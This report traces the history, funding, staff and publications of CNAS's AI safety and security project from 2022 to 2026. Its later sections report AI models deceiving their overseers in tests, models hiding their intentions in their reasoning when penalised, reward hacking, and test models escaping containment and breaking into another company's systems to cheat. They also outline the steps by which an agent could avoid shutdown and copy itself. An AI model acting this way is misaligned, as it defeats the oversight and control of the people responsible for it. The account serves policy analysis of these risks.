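The project page's list of works gives a rough measure of how much attention each subject received. The count below covers the entries from the March 2022 article on the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI through the August 2024 report on biology, except a Netflix documentary in which CNAS staff appear. Each work is counted under one subject, based on its title and CNAS's short description. Articles on armed robots count as military AI, and articles on China's AI count under chips and China unless they are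 mainly about military systems. Most entries have no date, so they are divided into periods by their order in the list.

| Subject | 2022 and 2023 (approximate) | 2024 (approximate) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Chips and China | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Dangers of general-purpose models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other present harms of AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The four works on general-purpose models are the two articles, one on propaganda and one on hijacked assistants, and the two reports by Drexel and Withers. Only the reports are about catastrophe. *Secure, Governable Chips* could reasonably count as a fifth work on general-purpose models, which would leave four on chips and China.

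The list also has large gaps. It omits *Frontier AI Regulation* and Scharre's 2024 report, even though that report describes the project. It also omits the 2022 report on arms control, the July 2023 report on military AI and China, an October 2023 report on chip smuggling, and CNAS's December 2024 paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. An older version of the project page shows more commentary, such as Withers's "The Time to Regulate AI Is Now".

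Adding those six reports and papers brings the totals to ten for military AI, seven for chips and China, six for general-purpose models and one for other harms. Military AI is the largest subject with or without them, so the work on frontier models added to the older work rather than replacing it. The frontier-model share looks larger by length than by number of titles, because most of the military entries are short articles and most of the frontier-model entries are full reports.

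## Renewal, a new name and loss of control, 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's three-year grant for the AI Safety and Stability project was due to run out in the summer of 2025. In June, according to grant listings, the funder recommended another $8,324,325 over three years, about 60 percent more than the first grant. Good Ventures lists the same purpose as in 2022, "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance", and the same focus area, potential risks from advanced AI. Nothing in that description suggests that Open Philanthropy had asked for a different project, but the project had a new name by the end of the year.

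### From "Safety" to "Security"

The project is now called AI Security and Stability, though its web address still contains the word "safety". A copy of CNAS's general AI page from November 17, 2025, still has the old name, with "Safety". On December 18, CNAS (2025) announced three new staff members for its "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security and Stability Initiative". The name changed between those dates, or earlier if the general page was out of date, as overview pages often are.

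The November copy also lists the AI Governance Forum, which CNAS later renamed the AI Leadership Forum. CNAS therefore replaced "safety" in the name of one AI project it had started during the Biden administration and "governance" in the name of another.

The federal government had changed its language on AI before CNAS did. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, describes the new tone. Within days of his second inauguration, President Trump signed an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that an overly restrictive approach would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations. The federal AI Safety Institute, whose consortium CNAS had joined in 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

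The administration was less wary of the word "security". Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI might soon create new national security risks, including from cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

CNAS's project page doesn't explain the new name. CNAS may have been adapting to officials who disliked talk of safety. It may also have wanted a name that suited a broader project, or preferred the usual word for a defense think tank's work. The dates fit all three explanations. The renamed project was the first version to list misalignment and loss of control among its subjects, so CNAS had not dropped the dangers that safety researchers worry about.

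### The project's aims in 2022 and later

The table compares the lines of work CNAS announced in August 2022 with those listed on the project page on October 23, 2026.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and dangers | Anticipate, prevent and mitigate catastrophic AI failures | Reduce risks from advanced AI in cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and finance; from misalignment or loss of control of AI agents; and from U.S.-China competition |
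| Military systems | Improve the Defense Department's processes for safe, secure and trusted AI | The same, with attention to concrete ways that military AI may fail |
| Chips and computing | Understand and shape opportunities for compute governance | The same, and preserve American advantage and leverage over computing hardware |
| China | No separate line | Understand Chinese decisions on AI and stability, and reduce risks in the two countries' security relationship |
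| Economic tools | No separate line | Advise on using economic policy to shape how AI develops and spreads |

In 2022 CNAS wrote of "catastrophic AI failures" without naming any. The newer page no longer calls the dangers catastrophic, but it is more informative because it names several and makes clear that the project covers models their developers can't control. It also refers to "agentic" systems, or agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, often over many steps.

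CNAS has also changed the introduction. The 2022 version began with nations that were investing in AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The current version begins with general progress in AI and describes the best systems as close to surpassing human experts in mathematics, coding and science. It then covers competition with China, followed by military uses.

Protecting America's lead is now a stated goal of CNAS's work on compute governance. The aim was ambiguous before, because the chip features that CNAS authors proposed in January 2024 could have protected that lead or enforced a safety rule, and CNAS didn't have to choose between the two. Transatlantic Security has left, so four CNAS programs take part instead of five.

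CNAS thanks Coefficient Giving on the page, and Open Philanthropy only took that name in late 2025, so CNAS can't have finished the page before then. The November 2025 copy of the general page still carried the older description. The list of aims therefore probably came after several publications on the same dangers, just as CNAS's general AI page had lagged behind its work on commercial models in 2023 and 2024.

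### Catastrophe in the publications of 2025

CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry*, published on April 22, 2025, is a report on the competition between the United States and China. It treats catastrophic risk as one of four areas in which AI could change the world, alongside the norms of war, the power of states over their citizens, and human genetic engineering. It lists dangers from AI in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear systems, then warns that people might lose control of AI agents. It compares this risk with NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and eventually reached Russia.

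NotPetya fits what Danzig meant by loss of control in 2018, because people released it and couldn't call it back. But it had no goals of its own, so the comparison doesn't cover an agent that worked to get around its operators, which would be a harder problem.

The report advises talking less about AI catastrophe. It argues that developing countries fear strict safety rules would keep them from using AI fully, much as countries without nuclear weapons distrusted those that had them. China has encouraged this fear, and American warnings about AI therefore help it win friends. The report also calls China's weak safety culture "likely the greatest risk vector" and argues that the spread of Chinese AI therefore makes a catastrophe more likely. It concludes that outcompeting China in the spread of AI may do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing.

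It recommends that the United States widen its lead in computing, data, talent and institutions "more aggressively", and put less emphasis on risk when presenting AI to the world. It also recommends that American diplomats keep working on safety norms, but more discreetly, and proposes a presidential council on AI and a fund to help democracies use the technology well.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about China, which has the same weakness as it did in *Catalyzing Crisis* a year earlier, because the most capable systems were mainly American. A large lead might give American companies time to test their models, or they might use that time to extend the lead. CNAS authors had warned since 2017 that competitors in a hurry neglect safety. The report acknowledges that safety advocates fear a race, but argues that it has already begun and that there is no feasible alternative. Yet it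 rates the chance of cooperation with China on catastrophic risk as "medium-low", the highest rating of its four areas.

In November, Egan and colleagues also wanted America to lead, but they argued that the country had to manage AI's risks to stay ahead. They wrote that a serious accident could turn the public against AI, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had set back nuclear power for decades. Their colleague Scharre had cited Three Mile Island in 2016 for a different reason, to show that complex systems fail in ways nobody foresees.

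The dangers they list include automated cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and "potential loss of control". They admit that these scenarios are very uncertain and that early rules would have to be based on projections. But they think waiting would be worse, because safeguards take time to develop. The government was also poorly placed to judge the danger for itself, since private owners held almost 94 percent of American computing power and a few companies had most of the expertise.

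Their nine recommendations would strengthen the government in three ways.

- **Knowing what is happening.** CAISI would lead the government's work on AI risks and receive enough money to do it. Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies.
- **Changing policy quickly.** A working group on AI and national security would bring agencies together and report regularly to Congress. Officials would plan in advance for particular emergencies.
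- **Responding to incidents.** Government and industry would rehearse together and review each incident afterwards. The United States would also discuss good practice with other countries, including adversaries.

Egan and colleagues wanted officials to prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate. Scharre had gone further in March 2024, when he asked for binding rules before anyone had been harmed. The title of Egan and colleagues' paper seems to be a reply to Vance, whose remark about "paralyzing" AI they quote in the first paragraph. They presented their advice in terms his administration could accept.

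Founders Pledge, another philanthropic organization, paid for the report, but CNAS lists it on a page where CNAS thanks only Coefficient Giving. The list therefore doesn't reliably show what the 2025 grant funded.

In September 2025, CNAS published *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report on whether AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Attackers already have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders must protect everything. AI had so far helped defenders narrow the gap by letting them watch more systems and respond faster, but Withers gave three reasons why this might not last.

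The first is the cost of running a model. Older automated tools were cheap to run, but the best new models use a lot of computing power on each problem. A company with ten thousand machines to protect may not be able to afford to run the best model on all of them, while an attacker can run it against just one.

The second is full automation. Cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. A system that could carry out every step by itself, from scouting the target to doing the damage, would remove that limit. It would also leave people less time to stop a conflict from escalating, the "flash war" problem CNAS authors had written about for a decade.

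The third factor is reliability. If a hospital's defensive system shuts down the wrong machines, it causes the kind of disruption an attacker would want. An attacker whose tool misfires loses much less, especially if he doesn't mind harming bystanders.

Withers thought that research and policy could still influence whether AI favored cyber attackers or defenders. He recommended more research on AI for cyber defense, better tests of models' cyber capabilities, stronger security at AI companies and clearer rules on liability for harm. He also wanted more resources for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, which linked cyber risk to the program's work on chips. In September 2025 he described models' ability to carry out complex attacks on their own as only "nascent", a judgment that was out of date within a year.

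The most far-reaching text of 2025 was *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short December 4 commentary from The Dispatch that CNAS reposted. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as human experts. Such a system might repeatedly improve its own design until it surpassed people at everything, possibly before anyone noticed. It could give its makers enormous power or "escape human control entirely".

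The commentary argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes because nobody knows whether AGI is possible, or whether people could control it or survive it. It doesn't predict that any of this will happen. In 2024 Drexel and Withers had set human extinction aside as too speculative for their purposes, but by the end of 2025 CNAS was circulating an argument that this uncertainty was a reason for officials to consider it.

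Opinion within CNAS varied. On July 30, The Center Square (2025) had published a commentary, which CNAS reposted, that complained of dramatic headlines about AGI. It argued that the country lacked a careful, evidence-based strategy for adopting AI, and that the excitement mostly brought the laboratories more users, data and revenue.

### Military AI in 2025

CNAS also continued its work on military AI. On March 10, 2025, its Defense Program launched a separate initiative on AI in future warfare. CNAS said the initiative would examine how the United States and its allies could use AI and autonomy in combat, what technical and policy changes this would require, and what advantages it might bring.

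CNAS promoted the initiative alongside a report by Josh Wallin on how the Pentagon should test AI and autonomous systems, which can be hard to explain and sensitive to their training data. A second report covered AI and nuclear weapons in the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. An article urged allies to make sure their military AI systems could work together. All three subjects would have fitted the 2017 initiative.

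### AI agents in 2026

On March 9, 2026, CNAS researchers Hayum, Egan and Withers answered a request from CAISI for advice on the security of AI agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) describes the main problem as trust. An agent chooses its own actions, so an organization that uses one is relying on its judgment. Its behavior comes from billions of learned numbers rather than the instructions in ordinary software, which people can read, test and repair, so nobody can point to the line of code that caused a mistake.

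Much of their advice concerns outsiders who hijack an agent with hidden instructions, a danger CNAS had written about in 2023. In one defense they describe, the agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrustworthy, so that a hidden instruction can't add new steps. A separate program then checks the details, such as whether a message's recipient is on an approved list.

The advice on misalignment went further than earlier CNAS work. Hayum and colleagues wrote that alignment failures can produce a compromised agent without any attacker. They cited tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, in which leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deliberately deceived the people overseeing them. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Hayum and colleagues saw "no promising alternative in sight" that would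 prevent such scheming altogether. They therefore recommended training that teaches models why some actions are wrong, testing throughout development, and monitoring after release.

Agents usually write out their reasoning as they work, which gives people monitoring them a chance to spot trouble. OpenAI found that when developers penalize a model for writing about misbehavior in this reasoning, it learns to hide its intentions and still misbehaves. A company that tried to make its records look clean this way could lose its best source of warning.

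Hayum and colleagues also returned to the question of keeping a human in the loop, on which Scharre and Danzig had disagreed. If an agent takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, they wrote, the result is "merely an illusion of oversight". They still wanted people to approve risky actions, but thought developers should decide in advance when an agent has to ask, because an agent that decides this itself may decide badly.

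They then described loss of control in the strong sense and said agents might soon achieve "cyberautonomy", the ability to survive and operate without any person in charge. An agent would have to establish itself on outside computers, earn money to pay for them, improve itself, avoid being shut down and copy itself to other machines. They considered the minimum abilities "not far off". They asked CAISI to find out at what point a model would have them and to study how agents behave on public platforms that let them run continuously.

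This is the first CNAS text discussed here that describes step by step how a general-purpose system could escape human control. It doesn't estimate how likely this is or how much harm it would do. Many of the experiments it cites took place in artificial settings, some designed to bring out bad behavior, so they show what models can do more clearly than how often they do it in ordinary use. The context is also commercial, since the advice opens with the prediction that agents will transform American productivity and presents security as a way to get organizations to adopt them.

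A real case came four months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for cyber skills had left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had directed them to do so. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan wrote in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (July 27, 2026) that the models had done it to cheat on the test.

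Scanlon and Egan called the breach a clear example of misalignment and compared it to a model that was told to prevent sorting errors in a list and deleted the list. The 2018 primer had described such reward hacking in narrow programs that could do little damage, but in 2026 it appeared in systems able to break into another company.

They also gave evidence that the fault was common. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had found that at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had cheated or tried to.

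The incident was a limited loss of control. OpenAI apparently didn't know for about a week that its models had escaped, so it couldn't stop them during that time. But Hugging Face detected the attack, withdrew the stolen passwords and repaired the weaknesses. By the definition in *Catalyzing Crisis*, the incident was far from a catastrophe. Scanlon and Egan wrote within a week of the disclosure, before OpenAI had finished its technical review, so their account of what the models were trying to do was provisional.

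They set four priorities for Washington:

- **Alignment research.** Officials should bring the companies together and assure them that honest cooperation on alignment won't break antitrust law.
- **Unreleased models.** One of the models involved had not been released, and no public body oversaw such systems. The White House should extend its existing oversight of AI to powerful models that companies use internally.
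- **Incident reports.** Companies should have to report serious incidents, including those that harm nobody outside the company and can therefore stay hidden. A bill introduced in June 2026 by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require this.
- **Money for CAISI.** It had about $10 million a year, against roughly $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS and two other think tanks had suggested between $59 million and $100 million.

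Egan contributed to both this commentary and the November 2025 report. In the report, compulsory information sharing was a plan for officials to keep in reserve, but after the breach she and Scanlon wanted compulsory reporting immediately.

Hayum returned to the subject later in 2026 with a report called "Sovereign Agents". According to CNAS's summary, it opens with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests that summer. Scanlon and Egan had described a single publicly known escape. Disclosures from four companies make it harder to blame one laboratory's poor precautions. The title suggests a connection with the cyberautonomy that Hayum and his colleagues had described in March.

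CNAS's regional experts also took up loss of control. Jacob Stokes, the deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program, published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. He assumes that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how it would affect the balance of power between the United States and China. He doesn't predict whether or when it will arrive.

He proposes five ways AGI could affect that balance: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, "large-scale misalignment or loss of control", and political effects at home and abroad. He doubts that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth or power at a cost that made it worth using. He also doubts that China's AI community has made AGI its main goal, as Silicon Valley has, though Beijing is giving it more attention.

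None of Stokes's nine recommendations is for alignment research. Two could help with loss of control, by setting up diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI and a way to track when leading systems pass important thresholds. He also wants the government to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. A government that stole such a system would probably know less than its makers about how it was trained and what kept it under control, so stealing it could increase the fourth of his five effects.

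### Chips, Chinese models and markets

The project page lists 13 works published after the August 2024 report on biology. Judging by their titles and short descriptions, seven are about chips, Chinese AI, markets or other countries' efforts to build their own AI. Two are about military systems. Two more, one by Withers and one by Egan and colleagues, are mainly about dangers from general-purpose models. The remaining two, *Promethean Rivalry* and *Superpowers and AGI*, are about rivalry with China and treat catastrophe or loss of control as one part of that rivalry.

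The balance shifted further after November 2025, when economic and technological competition with China replaced military AI as the largest subject. Of the six works listed since then, five belong to the group on chips, China and markets, and the sixth is Stokes's report. Among the 21 older entries on the page, about 11 are on military AI, counting a documentary and two early publications missing from the 2022 to 2024 table.

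The list exaggerates this shift because it leaves out the March advice on agents, the July commentary and much of the Defense Program's work. The categories also overlap. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) examines the national security risks of China's advanced AI, so the report covers both a rival and the dangers of powerful models. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI and calls the threat "serious and growing". In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a CNAS podcast of March 13, 2026, Scharre discussed how different commercial markets for AI might create different national security risks, as well as a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military uses AI.

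CNAS itself presents loss of control mostly as part of the contest with China. On September 2, CNAS (2026) put Stokes's report first in a collection about whether to restrict China's access to chips and how to regulate Chinese models that anyone can download. In the collection, misalignment appears as one of five ways AGI might change the rivalry.

Military work continued through the autumn and increasingly involved the same kind of system. Scharre's "The AGI Moment", dated September 21, 2026, is about general-purpose AI that is approaching human-level performance. In a report dated September 30, Wallin and Carlton Haelig look for near-term opportunities to use AI agents across the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. On November 10, CNAS launched an AI Policy Lab, which it called a major expansion of its work on AI.

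CNAS also lists a commentary by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan on AI in nuclear weapons operations, a subject the program has covered since its early years. Drawing on alignment research, he warns that it is much easier to tell an agent what to accomplish than to spell out everything else that matters, and that a military that moves too fast may learn this from its own mistakes.

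## Which people, money and events moved the program

Paul Scharre is the only researcher who took part in every stage of CNAS's AI work, from the autonomous weapons project of 2014 to "The AGI Moment" in 2026. His main co-authors from the early years were not among the experts CNAS listed for the project in October 2026. Most of the people who wrote about frontier models first appeared in CNAS publications after the July 2022 grant.

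### The staff

Scharre joined CNAS in about 2014, judging by the seven years at the center it credited him with in 2021 (CNAS, 2021). He started as a senior fellow in the Defense Program and took over the technology program in 2017. On April 6, 2021, CNAS promoted him to vice president and director of studies, in charge of its research agenda, publications and research staff, so he had authority over all five programs that joined the safety project sixteen months later.

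Scharre's early colleagues worked mostly on war and on China. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was still writing with him in January 2021. Horowitz and Gregory Allen later took jobs at the Pentagon, Horowitz in its policy office and Allen at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Elsa Kania studied China's military technology. Their work for the program covered accidents, escalation and national power, but not frontier models.

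Tim Fist brought knowledge of chips from Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company where he had been head of strategy and governance. He had also held senior jobs in machine learning engineering. On March 22, 2024, CNAS (2024) announced that he was becoming an adjunct after about a year as a full-time fellow. The Org, a less reliable website of staff profiles, also points to a March 2023 start. Within about ten months of arriving, he had helped write *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Secure, Governable Chips*. He works on governing AI through computing hardware, according to CNAS's *Tim Fist*, which is one of the three lines of work that CNAS had announced before he came. He went on to direct emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, according to ITIF's *Tim Fist*, and kept his adjunct post.

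Caleb Withers provided much of the continuity after that, writing or co-writing at least seven texts on advanced AI between January 2024 and March 2026, on subjects including chips, biological weapons, cyberattacks and agents. He and Bill Drexel wrote the two 2024 reports on catastrophe. Drexel had already published on China and AI catastrophe with Hannah Kelley.

The project also covered the Pentagon's own systems. Josh Wallin, a computer scientist, came from a fellowship on the military's Joint Staff. His research on testing safety-critical systems was part of the AI Safety and Stability project, according to Lawfare's biography, *Joshua Wallin*. Michael Depp was a research associate focused on AI safety and stability, according to Lawfare's *Michael Depp*. Neither biography is dated, so it is unclear how soon after the grant CNAS created these posts.

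Janet Egan, Ben Hayum, Withers and Ruby Scanlon wrote the 2025 and 2026 texts that went furthest on loss of control. Vivek Chilukuri directs the technology program that Scharre once ran. In December 2025, six months after the second large grant, CNAS hired Daniel Remler, James Sanders and Liam Epstein as it expanded the project. Remler had spent three years at the State Department, where he helped write its first technology diplomacy strategy.

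The table lists the date each person arrived. Where no arrival date could be confirmed, it lists the earliest dated evidence of the person's AI work at CNAS, so he or she may have started earlier.

| Person | Arrival | First dated sign of AI work | Post in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scharre | About 2014 | October 2014 | Executive vice president |
| Michael Horowitz | Unconfirmed | October 2014 | Not on the project's list |
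| Gregory Allen | Unconfirmed | July 2017 | Not on the project's list |
| Elsa Kania | Unconfirmed | Autumn 2017 | Not on the project's list |
| Tim Fist | About March 2023 | July 2023 | Senior adjunct fellow |
| Bill Drexel | Unconfirmed | May 2023 | Not on the project's list |
| Caleb Withers | Unconfirmed | January 2024 | AI policy researcher |
| Josh Wallin | Unconfirmed | March 2025 | Fellow, Defense Program |
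| Michael Depp | Unconfirmed | None found | Not on the project's list |
| Janet Egan | Unconfirmed | November 2025 | Adjunct senior fellow |
| Vivek Chilukuri | Unconfirmed | None found | Director, technology program |
| Ben Hayum | Unconfirmed | March 2026 | AI policy researcher |
| Daniel Remler | December 2025 | 2026 | Senior fellow |

### Scharre's views on superintelligence and loss of control

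Scharre's two books were published at the start and end of the period when the program worked almost entirely on narrow and military AI. *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, though one chapter discusses the argument that machines smarter than people might escape human control. CNAS notes that the book won the 2019 Colby Award and that Bill Gates named it one of his five best books of 2018. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is about national power, and its battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions. *Promethean Rivalry* later urged the United States to widen its lead in the same four areas.

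His shorter statements show when he began to discuss the larger danger in his own name. In 2016 he mentioned general AI only in a footnote, and in March 2018, when a reporter asked him about disaster, he talked about the faults of existing systems. As late as August 2022, when he announced a project on catastrophic failures, he still used the vocabulary of his work on weapons.

By March 2024 he was asking for binding rules on commercial models, but he worried more about people misusing them than about developers losing control of them. In "The AGI Moment" (September 2026), he turned to AI that approaches human-level performance.

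This sequence shows when Scharre's publications changed. It is weaker evidence that his beliefs changed, because he knew Bostrom's argument from the start and had reasons to be careful with it in front of officials. It also does not show that he became much more concerned about loss of control in the strong sense. Unlike Hayum, Egan and Withers, he did not describe that danger in detail in his reports up to 2024.

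### What Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy's grants to CNAS for work on technology and AI come to $14,376,356. The amounts rose steeply in 2022.

| Awarded | Amount | Average per year | Share of CNAS's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 to September 2021 (five grants) | $902,633 | About $180,000 | Under 2 percent |
| July 2022, raised in April 2024 | $5,149,398 | About $1.7 million | About 13 percent |
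| June 2025 | $8,324,325 | About $2.8 million | About 20 percent of 2024 spending |

The shares are estimates. ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc* reproduces the center's tax filings, which give its spending for each fiscal year ending in September. The first row spreads the grants over the five years to 2022, during which CNAS spent $51.8 million, and the second compares the average payment with spending in 2023 and 2024. The third row's share is probably too high, because CNAS's spending has been growing and its filings for the years of the new grant will show a larger total. CNAS spent $11.8 million in 2023, less than its stated budget for that year, so the 2022 grant's share of actual spending was slightly larger than its share of the budget.

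The pre-2022 total of $902,633 leaves out one grant, the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended under biosecurity in March 2021 for a CNAS report on the lessons of COVID-19. Including it would raise the total to $1,152,633, but the report has no clear bearing on the AI work. A stricter count would also exclude the $660,352 for Danzig's project, which covered several technologies, leaving $242,281 specifically for AI.

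Adding up grants from other listings can count the same money twice. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists the 2025 grant twice, under Good Ventures and under Coefficient Giving. It also lists $332,688 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024. Open Philanthropy raised its grant by exactly that amount in April 2024, so the increase probably came through the community foundation.

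Payments show the grant's importance better than awards do. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which draws on tax filings, reports that Good Ventures paid CNAS $1,533,869 in 2023 and $1,918,660 in 2024. The 2024 payment on this single grant was slightly more than the annual cost of the whole Technology and National Security Program, which had started the AI work. Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc* puts that cost at $1.8 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The project shared its money among five programs, so Open Philanthropy was not funding the technology program alone.

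Some money may also have reached CNAS indirectly. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in the year to September 2023, according to CNAS's donor list. Founders Pledge and a German charity for "effective giving" each gave at least $100,000. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has close ties to Open Philanthropy. The list does not give the purpose of these gifts, so they can't simply be added to the AI total.

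ProPublica's filings show that Danzig was on CNAS's board of directors when Open Philanthropy funded his work in 2017, so he was less of an outsider than the separate grant suggests. Board members normally served without pay, as he did in the 2017 and 2018 fiscal years, but CNAS paid him $240,000 in 2019 and $190,000 in 2020. The reason isn't in the filings, but the payments began after the September 2018 grant for his outreach, so that work is a likely explanation. At least one CNAS board member was therefore interested in the risk of losing control of technology at least five years before it became a project for the research staff.

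### Five explanations and the dates

Scharre's own interest in catastrophe from general AI can't by itself explain why CNAS's agenda changed in 2022. He already had that interest in 2016, and his footnote on Bostrom came eighteen months before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Yet for four years after he began leading the AI initiative in 2017, it published on military accidents, strategic stability and competition. He may have had more influence over the agenda after he became director of studies in April 2021, and the safety project followed the next year. His interest could also explain why CNAS was willing to work with a funder that offered money for the subject, and why Open Philanthropy chose CNAS, since one of the October 2020 grants was for work by Scharre himself.

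The funder's priorities explain the 2022 date much better. If they shaped the program, new subjects should arrive with the money and match what the funder wants. In the month after the award, CNAS named catastrophic AI failures and compute governance as lines of work, and neither had been one before. Other foundations funded other subjects. Grantable records $100,000 from Carnegie Corporation in 2023 for unofficial talks on AI among nuclear-armed states, and the same sum from Founders Pledge to study an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.

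The publications fit this explanation less well. The first six that CNAS listed after the launch were mostly about armed robots, nuclear weapons and China, and a funder worried mainly about machines surpassing people is unlikely to have asked for those topics. Open Philanthropy may have been content with them, since it had written that work on nearer problems could serve its long-term aim. If so, the explanation is harder to test, because almost any competent research on AI and security would support it.

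The dates also don't show who came up with the 2022 project. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the planning grant, had also written the funder's essay on its AI governance grants. The planning grant paid CNAS to explore possible projects, so CNAS staff may have designed the 2022 project themselves and offered it to a funder whose views they knew. In that case, Open Philanthropy's priorities still mattered because CNAS took them into account without being instructed to.

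If new hires moved the program, its work should have changed soon after they arrived. Fist's case fits this closely. He joined in about March 2023 and published on frontier regulation that July, and judging by its publications, CNAS had never before employed a hardware specialist on its AI project. But CNAS had named compute governance in an announcement seven months before he arrived, so it more likely hired him to carry out a plan than adopted the plan because of him. The work also continued after Fist became an adjunct in March 2024, with Withers, Egan and Hayum writing about cyberattacks, incident response and agents. Hiring therefore helps explain how well and how soon CNAS could write about frontier models more than why it decided to start.

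ChatGPT did not cause the project, because the grant and the announcement both came before its release on November 30, 2022. It could have changed what the project was about, however. The 2022 description was military, and eight months after ChatGPT's release CNAS researchers were advising the White House on general-purpose models. CNAS's summary of *Catalyzing Crisis* opens with the "great excitement and fear" that followed ChatGPT. But GPT-4, new hires and official interest all arrived in the same months, so ChatGPT's effect can't be separated from theirs by date. Any effect seems to have taken time, since only one of the six pieces CNAS published early in 2023 was mainly about generative AI.

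If there was government demand for this work, there should be records of requests, and several of the texts on frontier models did answer one. The White House, the Commerce Department and CAISI all asked for comments between May 2023 and March 2026. These requests gave researchers an occasion to write and an official reader. But anyone could answer them, and nobody has produced a similar request from before August 2022.

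In 2025 a new administration that disliked talk of AI safety took office. CNAS changed the project's name and put more weight on American leadership, as this explanation would predict. But it kept writing about the dangers, and its work on loss of control became more specific. InfluenceWatch, citing a New York Times report of February 2026, says the Pentagon, the program's oldest audience, would bar service members from certain fellowships at CNAS and other institutions from that September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted officers to have a more rigorous and relevant education. CNAS nevertheless expanded its AI work that year, with money that did not depend on the Pentagon.

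### The dispute over donors' influence

The size of the 2022 grant connects CNAS to a wider argument about Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that the funder was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article feared this would draw Washington toward speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also feared that rules written with such catastrophes in mind would favor leading AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. The article was mainly about the fellows rather than CNAS's project, but the critics' first concern applies to any grant that pays experts to study a danger the funder has chosen.

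CNAS's work supports part of that complaint, since the center made catastrophic AI failures a line of research when Open Philanthropy paid for it. But it kept publishing on present harms, and most of its military and China work was unrelated to speculative scenarios.

Other critics object to CNAS's defense and government donors. InfluenceWatch, citing the Think Tank Funding Tracker database, reports that CNAS received $6,665,000 from Pentagon contractors, $3,985,000 from the American government and $2,805,001 from foreign governments between 2019 and 2023. These totals appear to be based on the minimum of each donation range in CNAS's donor lists, so the real totals may well be higher. By these figures, the contractors together gave about $1.3 million a year, somewhat less than Open Philanthropy's AI grant alone provided from 2022.

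For the AI program, the concern about contractors is that Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, which sell aircraft and drones, gain if the Pentagon buys autonomous systems sooner. The technology companies among CNAS's donors, which in 2023 included the chip companies Qualcomm and SK hynix as well as AI developers, also have a stake. CNAS authors were writing that year about rules for frontier models and controls on chips, both of which could cost these donors money or protect them from competitors.

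InfluenceWatch lists Open Philanthropy's AI grants in a table but does not criticize the AI project. It describes CNAS's leaders as former Democratic officials and politicians. This fits many of them but not the chief executive, Richard Fontaine, whom InfluenceWatch identifies in the same profile as a former adviser to the Republican senator John McCain.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, gave CNAS $25,000 that year. The Intercept included the gift in a January 2023 article on what it called the "influence-peddling operation" of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. CNAS's communications director, Shai Korman, said the money was for general support of its national security research and that CNAS had returned all of it. InfluenceWatch's account does not connect the gift to the AI project.

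CNAS's general reply is its policy on intellectual independence, under which it accepts money only if it keeps full control over its content. CNAS says it does not lobby or represent any donor's interests, and it refuses money from social-welfare groups that are mainly political. It usually refuses anonymous gifts but allows exceptions for individuals.

These commitments deal with control over what researchers write, but are less clear about access to the researchers. On the same page as the policy, CNAS tells companies that its corporate partners can use its network of experts and "shape strategic policy conversations". A contractor or an AI developer could have some influence without seeing a draft, by affecting which problems come up at a private dinner or whom a researcher thinks to call. No public record of such conversations exists, so neither CNAS nor its critics can use the policy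 to establish whether this happens.

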